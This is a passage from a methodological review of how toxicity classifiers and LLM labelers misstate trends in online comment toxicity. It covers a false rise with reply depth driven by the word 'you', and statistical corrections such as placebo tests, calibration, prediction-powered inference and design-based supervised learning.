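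Dividing each rise by the share of comments flagged brings the figures much closer together. Per doubling, toxicity rises by about 4.2% of its average level with the raters' labels, 3.9% with Detoxify at 0.6, 4.2% with IMSYPP, and 6.4% with Haiku's labels. A study reporting relative growth would therefore have found nearly the same result with Detoxify or IMSYPP.

That doesn't work for every trend. Within reply threads, which are smaller units than whole comment sections, the raters' toxic share rises by 0.15 points per doubling. With IMSYPP it rises by 0.35 points at the usual threshold but falls by 0.20 when the threshold is set to match the raters' flag rate, so the direction depends on the threshold. Haiku's labels give a rise of 1.93 points, almost 13 times the raters' figure. Part of this excess arises because Haiku flags more borderline comments, as single raters did. When the raters'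 votes are used to flag as many comments as Haiku does, the rise is 0.71 points, so most of the excess remains unexplained.

Significance tests don't show these differences in size. Yue and Vance applied one of the trend tests from the 2024 study to reply threads. With 21 length groups, the test found a significant trend in Haiku's labels (p = 0.017) but not in the raters' (p = 0.20). With groups that double in length, it found neither. A slope with a confidence interval would have given readers much more information.

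The difference in length between toxic and other conversations on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, was also much smaller when measured again. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) compared 946 toxic conversations with 123,811 others and found a median of 4 comments in the toxic ones and 3 in the others. An earlier study of 898 conversations had found medians of 11 and 6.

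Toxic conversations made up 22% of the earlier GitHub sample and 0.8% of the later one. The method of comparison could also produce some of the gap. If a single toxic comment makes a conversation count as toxic, longer conversations are more likely to count. If 1% of comments were toxic at random, about 3% of conversations with 3 comments would count as toxic, and about 10% of those with 10. Avalle and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the share of comments that were toxic.

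### Does toxicity rise deeper in a thread?

*The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (Saveski, Roy and Roy, 2021) analysed 1.18 million conversations that began with tweets by or about news outlets and candidates in the 2018 US midterm elections. Toxic conversations tended to have larger, wider and deeper reply trees. This result compares whole conversations, so it doesn't show whether replies become more toxic as a conversation continues. A toxic opening tweet might attract long chains of replies that become less toxic further down. *Analyzing Toxicity in Deep Conversations* (2024) found a similar pattern in eight Reddit forums, where toxicity generally faded within the first two or three levels of replies.

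In the raters' labels for Civil Comments, toxicity falls slightly deeper in a thread. Detoxify shows almost no trend, so a researcher using it would correctly conclude that toxicity doesn't rise with depth but might miss the small fall. IMSYPP exaggerates the fall. At its usual setting, it wrongly flags a third of harmless comments, though it does so less often deeper in a thread.

Claude Haiku 5.5 received the same question and definitions as the raters, but the share of comments it flagged rose by about 4.7 percentage points between the opening comment and the fifth reply level, while the raters' share fell by 0.6. On a 5% sample of the articles, the share flagged by Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose by 1.24 points per level. Under the decomposition described earlier, the increase in false positives with depth accounts for about 90% of the gap between each model's trend and the raters'.

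### The word "you"

Yue and Vance traced the false rise to comments that address someone directly. Haiku flagged 12% of the harmless comments without "you", "your" or a similar word, and 51% of those with at least four such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. The pattern held among comments of similar length, so length alone doesn't explain it.

People often address the person they are replying to. Among harmless comments, 23% of those that open a thread contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of those six or more levels down. A labeler that is more likely to flag comments containing "you" will therefore flag a larger share of harmless comments deeper in a thread. This false rise disappeared when only comments with the same number of second-person words were compared.

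Comments that say "you" may differ in other ways, such as by containing more questions or disagreement, so the researchers tested the effect of the word itself. They took all 24,116 comments in the 5% sample that contained second-person words and used a fixed rule to change "you" to "they" or "them" and "your" to "their". Haiku then labelled the original and rewritten comments in the same batch and in random order, so a change in the model between runs couldn't explain the result.

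Haiku's trend exceeded the raters' by 1.23 points per level before the rewriting and by 0.40 afterwards, so the rewriting removed two thirds of the false rise. When the researchers compared only comments within the same thread, the false rise disappeared entirely. For Sonnet, the rewriting removed 73% of the false rise overall.

The rule sometimes produces clumsy sentences, and the clumsiness itself could affect the labels. So Sonnet also paraphrased harmless replies in two ways, once keeping "you" and once using the third person. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the versions with "you" and 18.1% of those in the third person. Changing "they" to "you" in other harmless replies raised the share flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%. Haiku labelled one sentence, a recommendation to read an "awesome article", as toxic when it addressed "you" but not when it referred to "they".

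### Could Haiku be right and the raters wrong?

The evidence is mostly against the idea that Haiku detected hostility the raters missed, although direct address can be rude and the raters saw each comment alone. Even among comments to which no rater had objected in any way, Haiku's flag rate rose from 8% for those without second-person words to 43% for those with four or more. Raters who could see the comment being answered didn't find a rise with depth either.

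Among the comments that the raters called harmless, the share that the news sites' moderation rejected rises by 0.25 points per level of depth, and the share that at least one rater called an attack on an identity group rises by 0.12 points. Some of the increase in hostility may therefore be real, but it would explain at most about a quarter of the rise in Haiku's false positives.

Nobody rated the rewritten comments in the rewriting experiment. "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" may well seem ruder than the same sentence about "they". If people would also have judged some third-person versions less toxic, part of the fall in Haiku's flags was correct. It is therefore uncertain how much of the rise the word "you" itself causes. This doesn't affect the comparison on the original comments, where the raters' toxicity labels fall with depth and Haiku's flags rise.

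Three attempts to correct Haiku's false rise made it larger. The false rise grew by 0.26 points per level when the prompt told Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself. It grew from 1.24 to 2.07 when the model was allowed to reason at length before answering, and it also grew when Haiku was shown the comment being answered.

Asking for a score from 0 to 100 and flagging only as many comments as the raters did reduced the false rise to 0.39 points per level, about a third of its original size. This version of Haiku and the same version of Sonnet agreed with the raters better than any of the five open LLMs did, but distorted the depth trend most. Among the open models, Qwen, OLMo-2, Granite and Llama exceeded the raters' trend by 0.18 to 0.26 points, while Google's Gemma 3 showed no detectable excess. All seven LLMs flagged harmless comments more often when the comments contained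 "you".

Detoxify also flags harmless comments more often when they contain "you", but its false positives are so much rarer than Haiku's that this has little effect on the trend. When Detoxify flags comments at the same rate as the raters, the difference is about 3 percentage points, compared with 17 for Haiku.

The bias also varies by collection. In Reddit and Gab conversations that people had labeled for hate speech, the raters' labels fell by 2.52 and 1.95 points per reply level. When the researchers asked Haiku about hate speech rather than toxicity, its labels fell by 1.19 and 1.01 points, about half as much as the raters'. Haiku also flagged "you" too often in these conversations, but only by 3 to 6 points. In dialogues between people and chatbots, "you" made no difference to its false positives. Claude was the only commercial model family in the study, so GPT or Gemini labelers might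 behave differently.

### 471 estimates of a trend

Yue and Vance repeated such comparisons for seven sets of texts: Civil Comments, their 5% sample of it and five others. They measured up to five quantities in each set, which were the depth trend, the same trend within threads, the two length trends, and how much more often toxic comments receive toxic replies. The labelers never saw the preceding comment. The table groups the 471 results.

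| Result compared with the human labels | Estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, smaller | 248 | 53% |
| Same direction, larger | 115 | 24% |
| Significant trend lost | 36 | 8% |
| Significant trend created | 31 | 7% |
| Opposite direction, neither significant | 21 | 4% |
| Significant trend reversed | 20 | 4% |

Three of the 31 created trends also point the opposite way from the human estimate, so 23 estimates in all are significant in the wrong direction.

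On this evidence, the direction of a trend is much more reliable than its size. About 5% of estimates are significantly wrong about direction, while 74% differ from the human figure by more than a quarter. For instance, the reply risk ratio in Civil Comments is 2.39 when measured by the raters' majority, 3.44 by Detoxify with its usual threshold and 1.80 by Haiku.

These percentages aren't the odds that a future study will be right, because many estimates come from the same comments and the 14 classifier settings are seven models with two thresholds each. The percentages also depend on the mix of trends, since a trend as small as the depth trend in Civil Comments can easily change sign, while a large true trend is hard to reverse. In four of the other collections, human-labeled toxicity rises significantly with depth within threads. All 62 results from labelers on those collections understate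 the rise, but only five reverse it.

Human labels can also give the wrong size for a trend. On Civil Comments, 94% of estimates based on labels from one randomly chosen rater differ from the majority's figure by more than a quarter. Because these errors are mostly unstructured, they usually make a trend look weaker.

Labelers with a kappa of at least 0.6 never reversed a trend or showed a significant one that was absent from the human labels, but they missed four significant trends. They also got the sizes of trends wrong. On Wikipedia talk pages, Detoxify reached a kappa of 0.91, perhaps partly because Unitary may have trained it on some of the same comments. The human labels rise by 7.27 points per step within a conversation, and Detoxify understates this rise by 0.54 points, or about 7%. An error of that size would rarely matter, but it is far larger than chance would produce.

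### Ranking news sites

Researchers also compare communities, for instance to find which newspaper has the most toxic comments. Fourteen news sites have at least 1,000 comments each in Civil Comments, which makes 91 pairs. In 74 of those pairs, one site clearly has a larger share of toxic comments according to the raters' labels.

Haiku reversed the order of 16 of the 74 pairs (22%), and a hate speech detection model from the Dynabench project reversed 19. Guessing would reverse about 37, so both models' rankings are better than chance, but a newspaper ranked worse than a rival by either model would have good reason to doubt the result. Detoxify's unbiased model reversed one pair at its usual threshold, and two other toxicity classifiers reversed none.

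Detoxify unbiased, s-nlp RoBERTa and martin-ha DistilBERT did well, but they had an advantage because they had learned at least partly from the Civil Comments raters' own labels. Yue and Vance also took their comments from the file that Jigsaw had released for training, so these models had probably seen many of the same comments with their labels. The results show how well a classifier can rank sites when it has learned from the raters who judge it. Reversals will probably be more common on a new site with other raters.

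### What this implies for Perspective

Yue and Vance couldn't run Perspective on their comments because Jigsaw no longer accepted new users. They instead used Detoxify's original model, which was trained on labels based on Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, but not on the Civil Comments labels. Like Perspective, it scores each text without its context, a design that Hartmann and colleagues criticise.

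Detoxify may be less accurate than Perspective on news comments. Perspective had an F1 of 0.79 in the test by TeBlunthuis and colleagues. Yue and Vance measured Detoxify's error rates at the raters' flag rate. If those rates applied to a sample with as many toxic comments as the one TeBlunthuis and colleagues used, the F1 would be roughly 0.64 for Detoxify's original model and roughly 0.80 for its unbiased model. Perspective's agreement with these raters may therefore have been closer to the unbiased model's than to the original model's.

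This makes it more likely that published comparisons of English news comments scored with Perspective have the right direction. It is much weaker evidence about the other collections in the study by Avalle and colleagues, such as Telegram channels or Usenet posts from the 1990s. A researcher who repeats a Perspective study with an LLM labeler could find escalation that the old study didn't, merely because the classifier changed.

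### Rankings of AI systems

Developers use toxicity scores to rank safety methods, and some now check the ranking with other scorers. *TIDIER* (Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for preventing image generators from producing hateful pictures. The researchers scored the images with LlavaGuard, a classifier that shares no components with their own method, and then rescored them with three other evaluators. The ranking of the methods stayed nearly the same, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.90, and one version of the researchers' own method scored lowest for toxicity on all three.

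Spearman's correlation compares only the ranks of the methods, so it can be high even if one evaluator finds twice as many hateful images as another. A correlation of 0.90 is also possible when closely ranked methods switch places. With ten methods, swapping first with second, third with fourth and so on would change every method's rank but still give a correlation of 0.94.

Some of the gaps in this study were small. With the image generator SDXL, two existing methods, SAFREE and SLD, had toxicity scores of 0.30 and 0.32, close to the unprotected generator's 0.31. With an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same scorer gave SAFREE 0.21 and SLD 0.17, reversing their order. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on the generator, so a second scorer can't determine which is better in general.

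The results for images may not carry over to text, but evidence from language models is similar. Welbl and colleagues' detoxification methods differed greatly in effect, and human raters and Perspective ranked them in largely the same order. But an update to Perspective changed the order of the models in HELM, which were closely matched.

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, dealt with such updates by rerunning all the competing methods and rescoring their output instead of copying published figures. Rescoring doesn't show whether the methods would rank the same under another scorer. This matters particularly for their own method, which makes small changes to the numerical form of a prompt until the continuation's toxicity score falls below 0.5. If the same scorer also produces the final scores, the comparison is circular.

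People may also rank methods by more than toxicity. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026) compared rewrites of toxic texts made with and without guidance about which passages were toxic. People preferred the unguided rewrite in 39 of 60 cases and the guided one in 15, with no clear preference in 6. They chose the guided rewrite for 14 of the 30 strongly toxic texts but only 1 of the 30 mildly toxic ones. A benchmark of mostly strongly toxic texts could therefore make guidance look more useful than a benchmark of mild ones would.

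The automatic ranking in that study combines the fall in Perspective's score with the similarity between the original and the rewrite, so it depends on how the two are weighted. Failed requests can also affect the ranking, because the program records a toxicity of 0.5 when a request fails. If an original scores 0.9 and its harmless rewrite should score 0.05, a failed request for the rewrite reduces the measured improvement from 0.85 to 0.4. This would favour methods with fewer failed requests.

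### When two classifiers agree

A second classifier that shares the first one's mistakes can seem to confirm a false trend. Suppose 8% of comments are toxic in both short and long conversations. Two classifiers each find 70% of the toxic comments, but they wrongly flag 5% of harmless comments in short conversations and 8% in long ones. Each would then flag 10.2% of comments in short conversations and 13.0% in long ones, a false rise in toxicity. If both learned their mistakes from the same raters, they may agree on every comment, but their agreement would not be further evidence of a rise.

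Detoxify is a weak check on Perspective because both reflect labels that Jigsaw collected. IMSYPP is a better one because its developers trained it on YouTube comments labeled with different categories. It also finds more toxicity under articles with more comments, which supports the direction of the trend that Avalle and colleagues reported.

They also published how often the three classifiers agreed on 100,000 random comments from each dataset. Agreement is almost automatically high when toxicity is rare. Two classifiers that each flagged 7% of comments at random would agree on 87% of all comments. Even if agreement were much higher, the remaining disagreements could still be concentrated in long conversations.

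Models from different developers can share a bias too. A researcher who doubted Haiku's rising depth trend and repeated the work with Sonnet would have found an even steeper rise. Llama, Qwen, OLMo-2 and Granite, from four other organisations, all shifted the trend in the same direction when they flagged as many comments as the raters. Detoxify's result would have contradicted Haiku's, revealing a problem, but without human labels the researcher couldn't have known which of the two was wrong.

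## Checking a measured change and correcting it with human labels

Human labels cost money, so it makes sense to start with checks that don't need them. A trend that fails any of these checks is suspect, but it can pass them all and still be false.

### Checks that need no new labels

The easiest check is to recompute the change at several thresholds. On Civil Comments, the share of comments IMSYPP labels toxic rises with thread length at its usual threshold and falls at a stricter one, so a researcher who tried both would know not to trust either result. But varying the threshold can't reveal a bias that is present at every threshold. Yue and Vance had Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet rate comments from 0 to 100, then varied the threshold so that the share counted as toxic ranged from 2% to 30%. The ratings overstated the depth trend at every threshold, by 0.21 to 1.22 percentage points per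 reply level. The toxic share according to human raters fell by only 0.16 points per level on these comments, so a researcher using the models' ratings would have seen a rise at every threshold.

Comparing two classifiers is easier if both flag the same share of texts. Otherwise the one that flags more will often show a larger change in percentage points for that reason alone. To match the shares, the researcher can rank the texts from both sides of the comparison together by each classifier's scores and flag the top 8%, for example. Flagging the top 8% of each side separately would make the two sides' flag rates equal and erase any change. The second classifier should also be trained on different labels, or it may repeat the first one's mistakes.

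If particular words seem to cause false flags, the researcher can change them in a copy of the texts and recompute the trend, as Yue and Vance did with "you". The classifier should score the originals and the edited copies in the same run, because labels can change between runs. When Haiku labelled the same sample again in a later batch, 2.4% of its flags changed.

A test that needs no human labels predicts how misleading a classifier will be. Yue and Vance changed "they" to "you" in harmless comments and measured the relative rise in the flag rate for Haiku, Sonnet and 14 classifier settings. Labelers with a larger rise also tended to have a false-positive rate (FPR) that increased more steeply with reply depth, relative to their overall FPR (rank correlation 0.90).

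A simpler version compares only texts with the same number of suspect words. The count matters because when Yue and Vance separated comments only by whether they contained "you", a fifth of the rise in Haiku's false positives remained.

Editing comments can't reveal a trigger that nobody suspects, and it may remove only part of a bias. In one test, Haiku's input also included the comment being answered. Among replies where either the reply or the comment it answered addressed someone, rewriting both removed only 25% of the false rise.

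### The placebo test

With some human labels, a researcher can test directly for structured false positives by running the classifier on texts from both sides of the comparison that raters called harmless. Judged by the human labels, any of these texts that the classifier flags is a false positive. If it flags a larger share of them on one side, its false positive rate (FPR) differs between the sides.

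To check whether the classifier's false positive rate (FPR) changed, the researcher has people label random samples of texts from before and after the change, then compares how often the classifier flags the harmless ones. Suppose it flags 5% of harmless texts before the change and 8% after. With 1,000 harmless texts from each period, the 95% margin of error on the difference in FPR is 2.2 points, so the check would detect the 3-point increase. With 500 from each period, the margin is just over 3 points, so the result would be unclear.

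For a trend over many levels, the same test computes the trend among harmless texts only. The next table gives two such placebo statistics from Yue and Vance. The first is the change in the flag rate per reply level. The second is a risk ratio, or how much more often a labeler flags a harmless reply if it also flagged the harmless comment being answered.

| Labeler | Points per reply level | Risk ratio |
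|---|---|---|
| One human rater | +0.01 | 1.43 |
| Detoxify original, raters' flag rate | +0.07 | 2.91 |
| IMSYPP, usual setting | −0.74 | 1.75 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, its own verdicts | +1.02 | 1.83 |

If false positives were unrelated to the structure of a conversation, the first figure would be 0 and the second would be 1. Even a single human rater has a risk ratio of 1.43, because borderline comments tend to attract borderline replies. A classifier's result should therefore be compared with a human rater's as well as with the ideal value. A classifier can also do well on one trend and badly on another. Detoxify's false positives hardly change with depth, but they cluster strongly between comments and their replies.

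The placebo test doesn't detect changes in the true-positive rate (TPR). These changes are harder to measure because toxic texts are rare. With 1,000 labels from each side and a prevalence of 8%, the margin of error on a difference in TPR is about 14 percentage points. A change that large, however, would move the flag rate by only about 1.1 points.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend a more general test that covers both kinds of error. The researcher fits one model that predicts the classifier's flag from the human label alone, and another that also uses the variables under study, such as the period or the group. If the second model fits significantly better, the errors vary with those variables. Even a trivial difference will be significant in a large enough sample, so the size of the difference matters too.

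### Why overall agreement is not enough

A single agreement figure measures how many mistakes a classifier makes but not where they occur, so even a kappa of 0.9 does not determine the direction of the depth trend on Civil Comments. At a kappa of 0.5, a labeler could report any trend from −3.02 to +7.12 points per level.

The same calculation works in reverse. A researcher who had only Haiku's flags and its overall numbers of correct and false flags could conclude that the true trend was between −3.57 and +8.81 points per level, so toxicity might be falling, constant or rising fast.

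Choosing the labeler or prompt that agrees best with the raters doesn't solve the problem either. The results for Haiku and Sonnet showed this for labelers. Yue and Vance also compared four prompts for Haiku, and the one with the highest agreement, which included eight labelled examples, raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but increased the false rise by 0.29 points per level.

Agreement becomes informative when the researcher measures it separately in each place that the trend compares. For the depth trend, people label comments at every reply level, and the researcher calculates the TPR and FPR at each. For the reply risk ratio, people have to label both the comment and its reply, because the ratio depends on whether the same conversations contain both a toxic comment and a toxic reply. If the researcher has only the chance that each comment was toxic, as estimated from Haiku's answers, the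 ratio could be anything from 0 to 16.

The standard correction, dividing the measured trend by TPR − FPR, has the same weakness as a single agreement figure, and it more than doubled Haiku's false rise. Yue and Vance simulated this correction with 2,000 human labels for each of their 471 estimates, repeating each simulation 500 times. A 95% interval should contain the human-labelled figure about 95% of the time, but for 89% of the estimates the corrected interval contained it less than 90% of the time, and for at least half it almost never did. Where the formula gave an answer, the correction moved the estimate further from the human-labelled figure in 56% of cases.

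### Labelling one period and extrapolating to others

A researcher who tracks toxicity every week for a year may not be able to afford labels for every week. Wu and Resnick's Calibrate-Extrapolate method uses labels from one base period to interpret the classifier's scores in all the others.

In the calibration phase, the researcher divides the base period's texts into bands by score and has people label a random sample from each band. Most texts have low scores and few of those are toxic, so a simple random sample would contain few toxic texts. Labelling a larger share of the high-scoring texts gives a more precise estimate for the same money. The calibration curve is the share of toxic texts at each score. The table shows an invented forum with three bands.

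| Score | Share of comments, base month | Toxic share of labelled comments | Share of comments, later month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 80% | 2% | 76% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 15% | 20% | 17% |
| Above 0.7 | 5% | 60% | 7% |

Weighting each band's toxic rate by its share of the forum's comments gives a prevalence in the base month of 0.80 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 60 = 7.6%. If the researcher labelled equally many comments in each band and didn't weight the results, the estimate would be 27%, far above the forum's actual prevalence.

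In the extrapolation phase, the researcher has scores for the later month but no labels, and has to assume either equal calibration or equal error rates. Under equal calibration, the calibration curve stays the same, so 60% of comments scoring above 0.7 are still toxic, and the rates in the lower score ranges are also unchanged. The prevalence is then 0.76 × 2% + 0.17 × 20% + 0.07 × 60% = 9.1%.

If error rates are equal, the distribution of scores stays the same within toxic comments and within harmless ones. In the base month, 39% of toxic comments and 2.2% of harmless ones scored above 0.7. For 7% of all comments to score that high, about 13% must be toxic, and the other two bands give similar answers. The same scores imply a rise of 1.5 percentage points under one assumption and more than 5 under the other.

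Wu and Resnick applied both versions to comments on news stories in 2022. They took equal numbers of comments about each story from Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube, so that a controversial story couldn't dominate one platform's sample. They calibrated using labels for about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021. Five crowd workers in the United States judged each comment using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Wu and Resnick's main estimates of the share of comments that were toxic in 2022 are 12.93% on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit.

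In May 2022, Perspective began to give many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick fitted separate curves for the versions before and after the change, using the same labelled comments from August 2021. Both versions scored comments too high, and fewer than half of the comments with a score of 0.5 were toxic. The curves also differed between platforms. A YouTube comment with a score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic than a comment with the same score from either of the other two platforms.

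When Wu and Resnick assumed a stable calibration curve, their estimates changed little after the update, rising slightly on Reddit and YouTube and falling slightly on Twitter/X. When they assumed stable score distributions, the estimates fell sharply, as did the uncorrected averages. A lasting fall in toxicity on all three platforms in the week of a software update is implausible, so they think the stable curve suits this task better. But all their labels came from August 2021, so they couldn't check whether the curve still held at the end of 2022.

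The ranking of the platforms also depended on the choice of assumption. Towards the end of 2022, Twitter/X was more toxic than Reddit if the curve was stable, but less toxic if the score distributions were stable. The uncertainty from this choice was much larger than the sampling error, so an ordinary confidence interval would have made either ranking look more certain than it was.

Two checks can help with the choice between assumptions. One is to repeat the whole calculation with a second, independent classifier. If the two classifiers give similar prevalences under only one assumption, that assumption is more plausible. The other is to label a second sample from a late period and see which property stayed the same. This takes more work but tests the assumption on the texts in question.

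Assuming a stable curve also limits how much change a weak classifier can show. If the share of toxic texts is 20% at the lowest scores and 60% at the highest, the estimate for any period must fall between 20% and 60%, even if the true share was outside that range. A researcher who uses such a classifier could therefore conclude that toxicity was stable when it had changed.

### Combining scores with labels from both sides

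Labels from every side of the comparison make these assumptions unnecessary. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine a classifier's output for a large collection with human labels for a small random sample. For the prevalence of toxic texts, their method and its later refinements amount to this formula:

estimated prevalence = toxic share of the labelled sample + λ × (flag rate of the unlabelled texts − flag rate of the labelled sample)

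If the sample has a higher share of flagged texts than the rest of the collection, it probably also has too many toxic ones, so the second term lowers the estimate. The number λ (lambda) sets the size of this correction. With λ = 0 the researcher ignores the classifier, and λ = 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the classifier is biased. This is because a random sample has, on average, the same flag rate as the whole collection, so the second term averages zero.

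To compare two conditions, the researcher applies the formula to each and subtracts one result from the other. In an invented example, a study compares a chronological feed with a ranked feed, using 100,000 unlabelled and 1,000 labelled posts from each.

| | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate, unlabelled posts | 10.2% | 13.0% |
| Flagged, labelled sample | 105 | 128 |
| Toxic according to raters | 84 | 79 |
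| Both flagged and toxic | 59 | 55 |

With λ = 0.5, the estimate for the chronological feed is 8.4 + 0.5 × (10.2 − 10.5) = 8.25%. For the ranked feed it is 7.9 + 0.5 × (13.0 − 12.8) = 8.0%. The variance of each estimate is

variance of (label − λ × flag)/n + λ² × variance of flag/N

where n is the number of labelled posts and N the number of unlabelled ones. Adding the variances for the two feeds, taking the square root and multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error on the difference.

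| Method | Ranked minus chronological (points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | +2.8 | 0.3 |
| Human labels alone | −0.5 | 2.4 |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Combined, λ = 0.5 | −0.25 | 2.0 |

The classifier alone gives a precise estimate of a rise, but the combined estimate with λ = 0.5 excludes a rise that large. The classifier's flags add some information, since reaching the same margin of 2.0 with human labels alone would take about 1,400 posts per feed.

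With λ = 1, however, the margin is wider than it would be without the classifier. *PPI++* (2023) describes this weakness, which the original method has when the predictions are poor, and fixes it by choosing λ from the data.

The researcher must label a separate sample from each feed and calculate a correction for each. A single correction, calculated from one feed or from the pooled samples, would subtract the same amount from both flag rates and leave the false rise of 2.8 points in place. The labelled posts must also be a random sample of the posts under study, and they should not be in the classifier's training data, or the classifier will seem more accurate than it is on the rest.

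*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) warns that replacing the classifier's flags with human labels wherever those exist can leave an estimate biased. In the example, the labels would replace about 1% of the flags, leaving the rest unchanged.

### Regressions and unequal sampling

Many studies estimate a slope or use several explanatory variables, and many label some kinds of text more often than others. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed design-based supervised learning (DSL) for such cases. The researcher trains a model on the labelled texts to predict the human label from the classifier's output and other information, then gives every text a corrected label:

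corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction)/probability of labelling

The second term is zero for a text that nobody labelled. Suppose the prediction for a toxic comment is 0.3 and the comment had a 10% chance of being selected for labelling. Its corrected label is 0.3 + 0.7/0.1 = 7.3 if people labelled it and 0.3 if they didn't. The average over many possible samples is 0.1 × 7.3 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 1, the right value for a toxic comment. The researcher then uses the corrected labels in the regression. Predictions for each part of the data come from a model trained on the other parts, so that no comment's label influences its prediction.

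The correction works no matter how bad the predictions are, as long as the researcher knows each text's chance of selection and none is zero. Labelling only flagged texts would break this rule, because the correction couldn't account for toxic texts that the classifier missed. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, regressions used uncorrected labels that were 90% accurate, and their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

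*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) found that DSL often reduced bias more than prediction-powered inference, but that its performance varied more between datasets.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose maximum-likelihood adjustment, which fits the regression of interest together with a second model of how the classifier's flag depends on the human label and the other variables. In their simulations, with 100 to 400 human labels, it was the only one of four correction methods that worked whether or not the errors were structured, and whether the classifier measured the outcome or an explanatory variable. Unlike DSL, which relies on known selection probabilities, this method relies on a correct model of the classifier's mistakes. If that model left out "you", it might not remove Haiku's false rise.

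The same researchers advise analysing the human labels alone first. If those answer the question, no classifier is needed. Otherwise, the labels are still useful for the correction.

### How many labels a trend needs

Random sampling wastes labels if a few texts have most of the influence on a trend. In the trend with thread length, for example, comments in small threads have much larger weights than comments in big ones. A random sample of 250 comments may include only a handful of toxic comments from small threads.

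Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, sends people to the comments that matter most. After a small pilot, it buys labels in four waves. In each wave, the chance of selecting a comment is roughly proportional to

size of the comment's weight in the trend × √(p × (1 − p))

where p is the comment's predicted probability of being toxic. Among comments with equal weights, one with p = 0.5 is about 3.6 times as likely to be selected as one with p = 0.02. A small part of each wave is purely random, in case the predictions are wrong. The final estimate uses the same kind of correction as DSL, so poor predictions can make it less precise but can't bias it.

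The researchers tested several methods by simulating studies on collections that people had already labelled in full. The table gives coverage, the share of simulated studies whose 95% interval contained the correct figure. "Lowest" is the worst coverage for any combination of labeler, collection and quantity. Active inference is another method that selects more texts with uncertain scores.

| Method | Average, 250 labels | Lowest, 250 labels | Average, 1,000–8,000 labels | Lowest, 1,000–8,000 labels |
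|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threadsafe | 95% | 92% | 95% | 92% |
| Active inference | 94% | 85% | 95% | 82% |
| DSL | 93% | 79% | 94% | 87% |
| Human labels alone, random sample | 90% | 59% | 94% | 80% |
| PPI++ | 89% | 55% | 94% | 68% |
| One calibration curve for all texts | 21% | 0% | 9% | 0% |

PPI++ failed mostly on trends with thread or article length. These failures matter less for a simple comparison of two feeds, where every labelled post has the same weight. But rare toxicity causes a similar problem. If 1% of posts are toxic, a random sample of 250 labelled posts would include only two or three toxic ones, too few for the usual interval to be reliable.

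The method in the last row applies the stable-curve assumption of Calibrate-Extrapolate within a single collection. Its coverage fell as labels were added because the interval narrowed around a wrong value. Evidently, the likelihood that a comment with a given score was toxic varied with its position in the conversation. This is a good reason to check a curve with later labels, though it doesn't show that Wu and Resnick's curve was wrong for their weekly comparison.

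Threadsafe's good results come from its own developers, who also used these collections to choose its settings. But about half of the tests involved classifiers that had not been used in its development, and coverage was just as good in those tests.

For the depth trend on Civil Comments, the typical margin of error was 1.34 points per level with 250 labels, 0.54 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 8,000. A thousand labels were therefore enough to rule out Haiku's rise of 0.93, but even 8,000 were too few to distinguish the raters' slight fall of 0.12 from no trend. Detecting a classifier's error in the reply risk ratio took 8,000 to 16,000 labels, and in 6 of 14 cases 16,000 weren't enough.

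These budgets count labels rather than the raters needed to produce them. With one new rater per comment, the intervals were 1.53 times as wide as with the fixed majority labels, and with a majority of three new raters they were 1.16 times as wide. For the same number of ratings, having one person rate each of 3,000 comments would therefore give a more precise estimate than having three people rate each of 1,000. But single ratings measure the share of toxic votes, which can follow a different trend from the share of comments that a majority rates toxic.

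The researcher should fix the number of labels in advance, because ordinary 95% intervals generally lose their coverage guarantee if the results determine when labelling stops. Researchers who want to keep labelling until the answer is clear can use an *anytime-valid* method, such as the one developed in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026).

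### When the human labels contain errors

All these corrections move an estimate towards the human labels, including any mistakes in them. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, tested this on about 116,000 Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks. They estimated how the chance of an attack depended on whether the writer was logged in. They treated the combined judgement of a separate panel of crowd workers as the correct answer.

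When DSL used labels from two raters per comment, none of its 95% intervals in 200 simulated studies contained the correct answer. The estimates were off by 0.33 on average, hardly better than 0.39 without correction. Combining the two raters' labels didn't help much because people tend to make the same mistakes on difficult comments.

Chew and Williams solve this with a second stage of labelling. Raters label a random sample, and an expert or a larger panel reviews some of those comments. The method uses the reviewed comments to correct the raters' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the classifier. In the Wikipedia test, 97.5% of the resulting intervals contained the correct answer. The researchers suggest labelling 10% to 20% of the texts and reviewing 10% to 25% of those, concentrating on comments the raters disagreed about. Some comments the raters agreed on also need review,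 because both raters may have been wrong.

A reviewer's judgment of toxicity isn't automatically better than the raters'. If two groups of people see a comment differently, an expert who decides between them has chosen one group's view. Review makes sense when raters misread a comment or made a slip, but if the groups still disagree, results should be reported separately for each.

### Testing a rate against a limit

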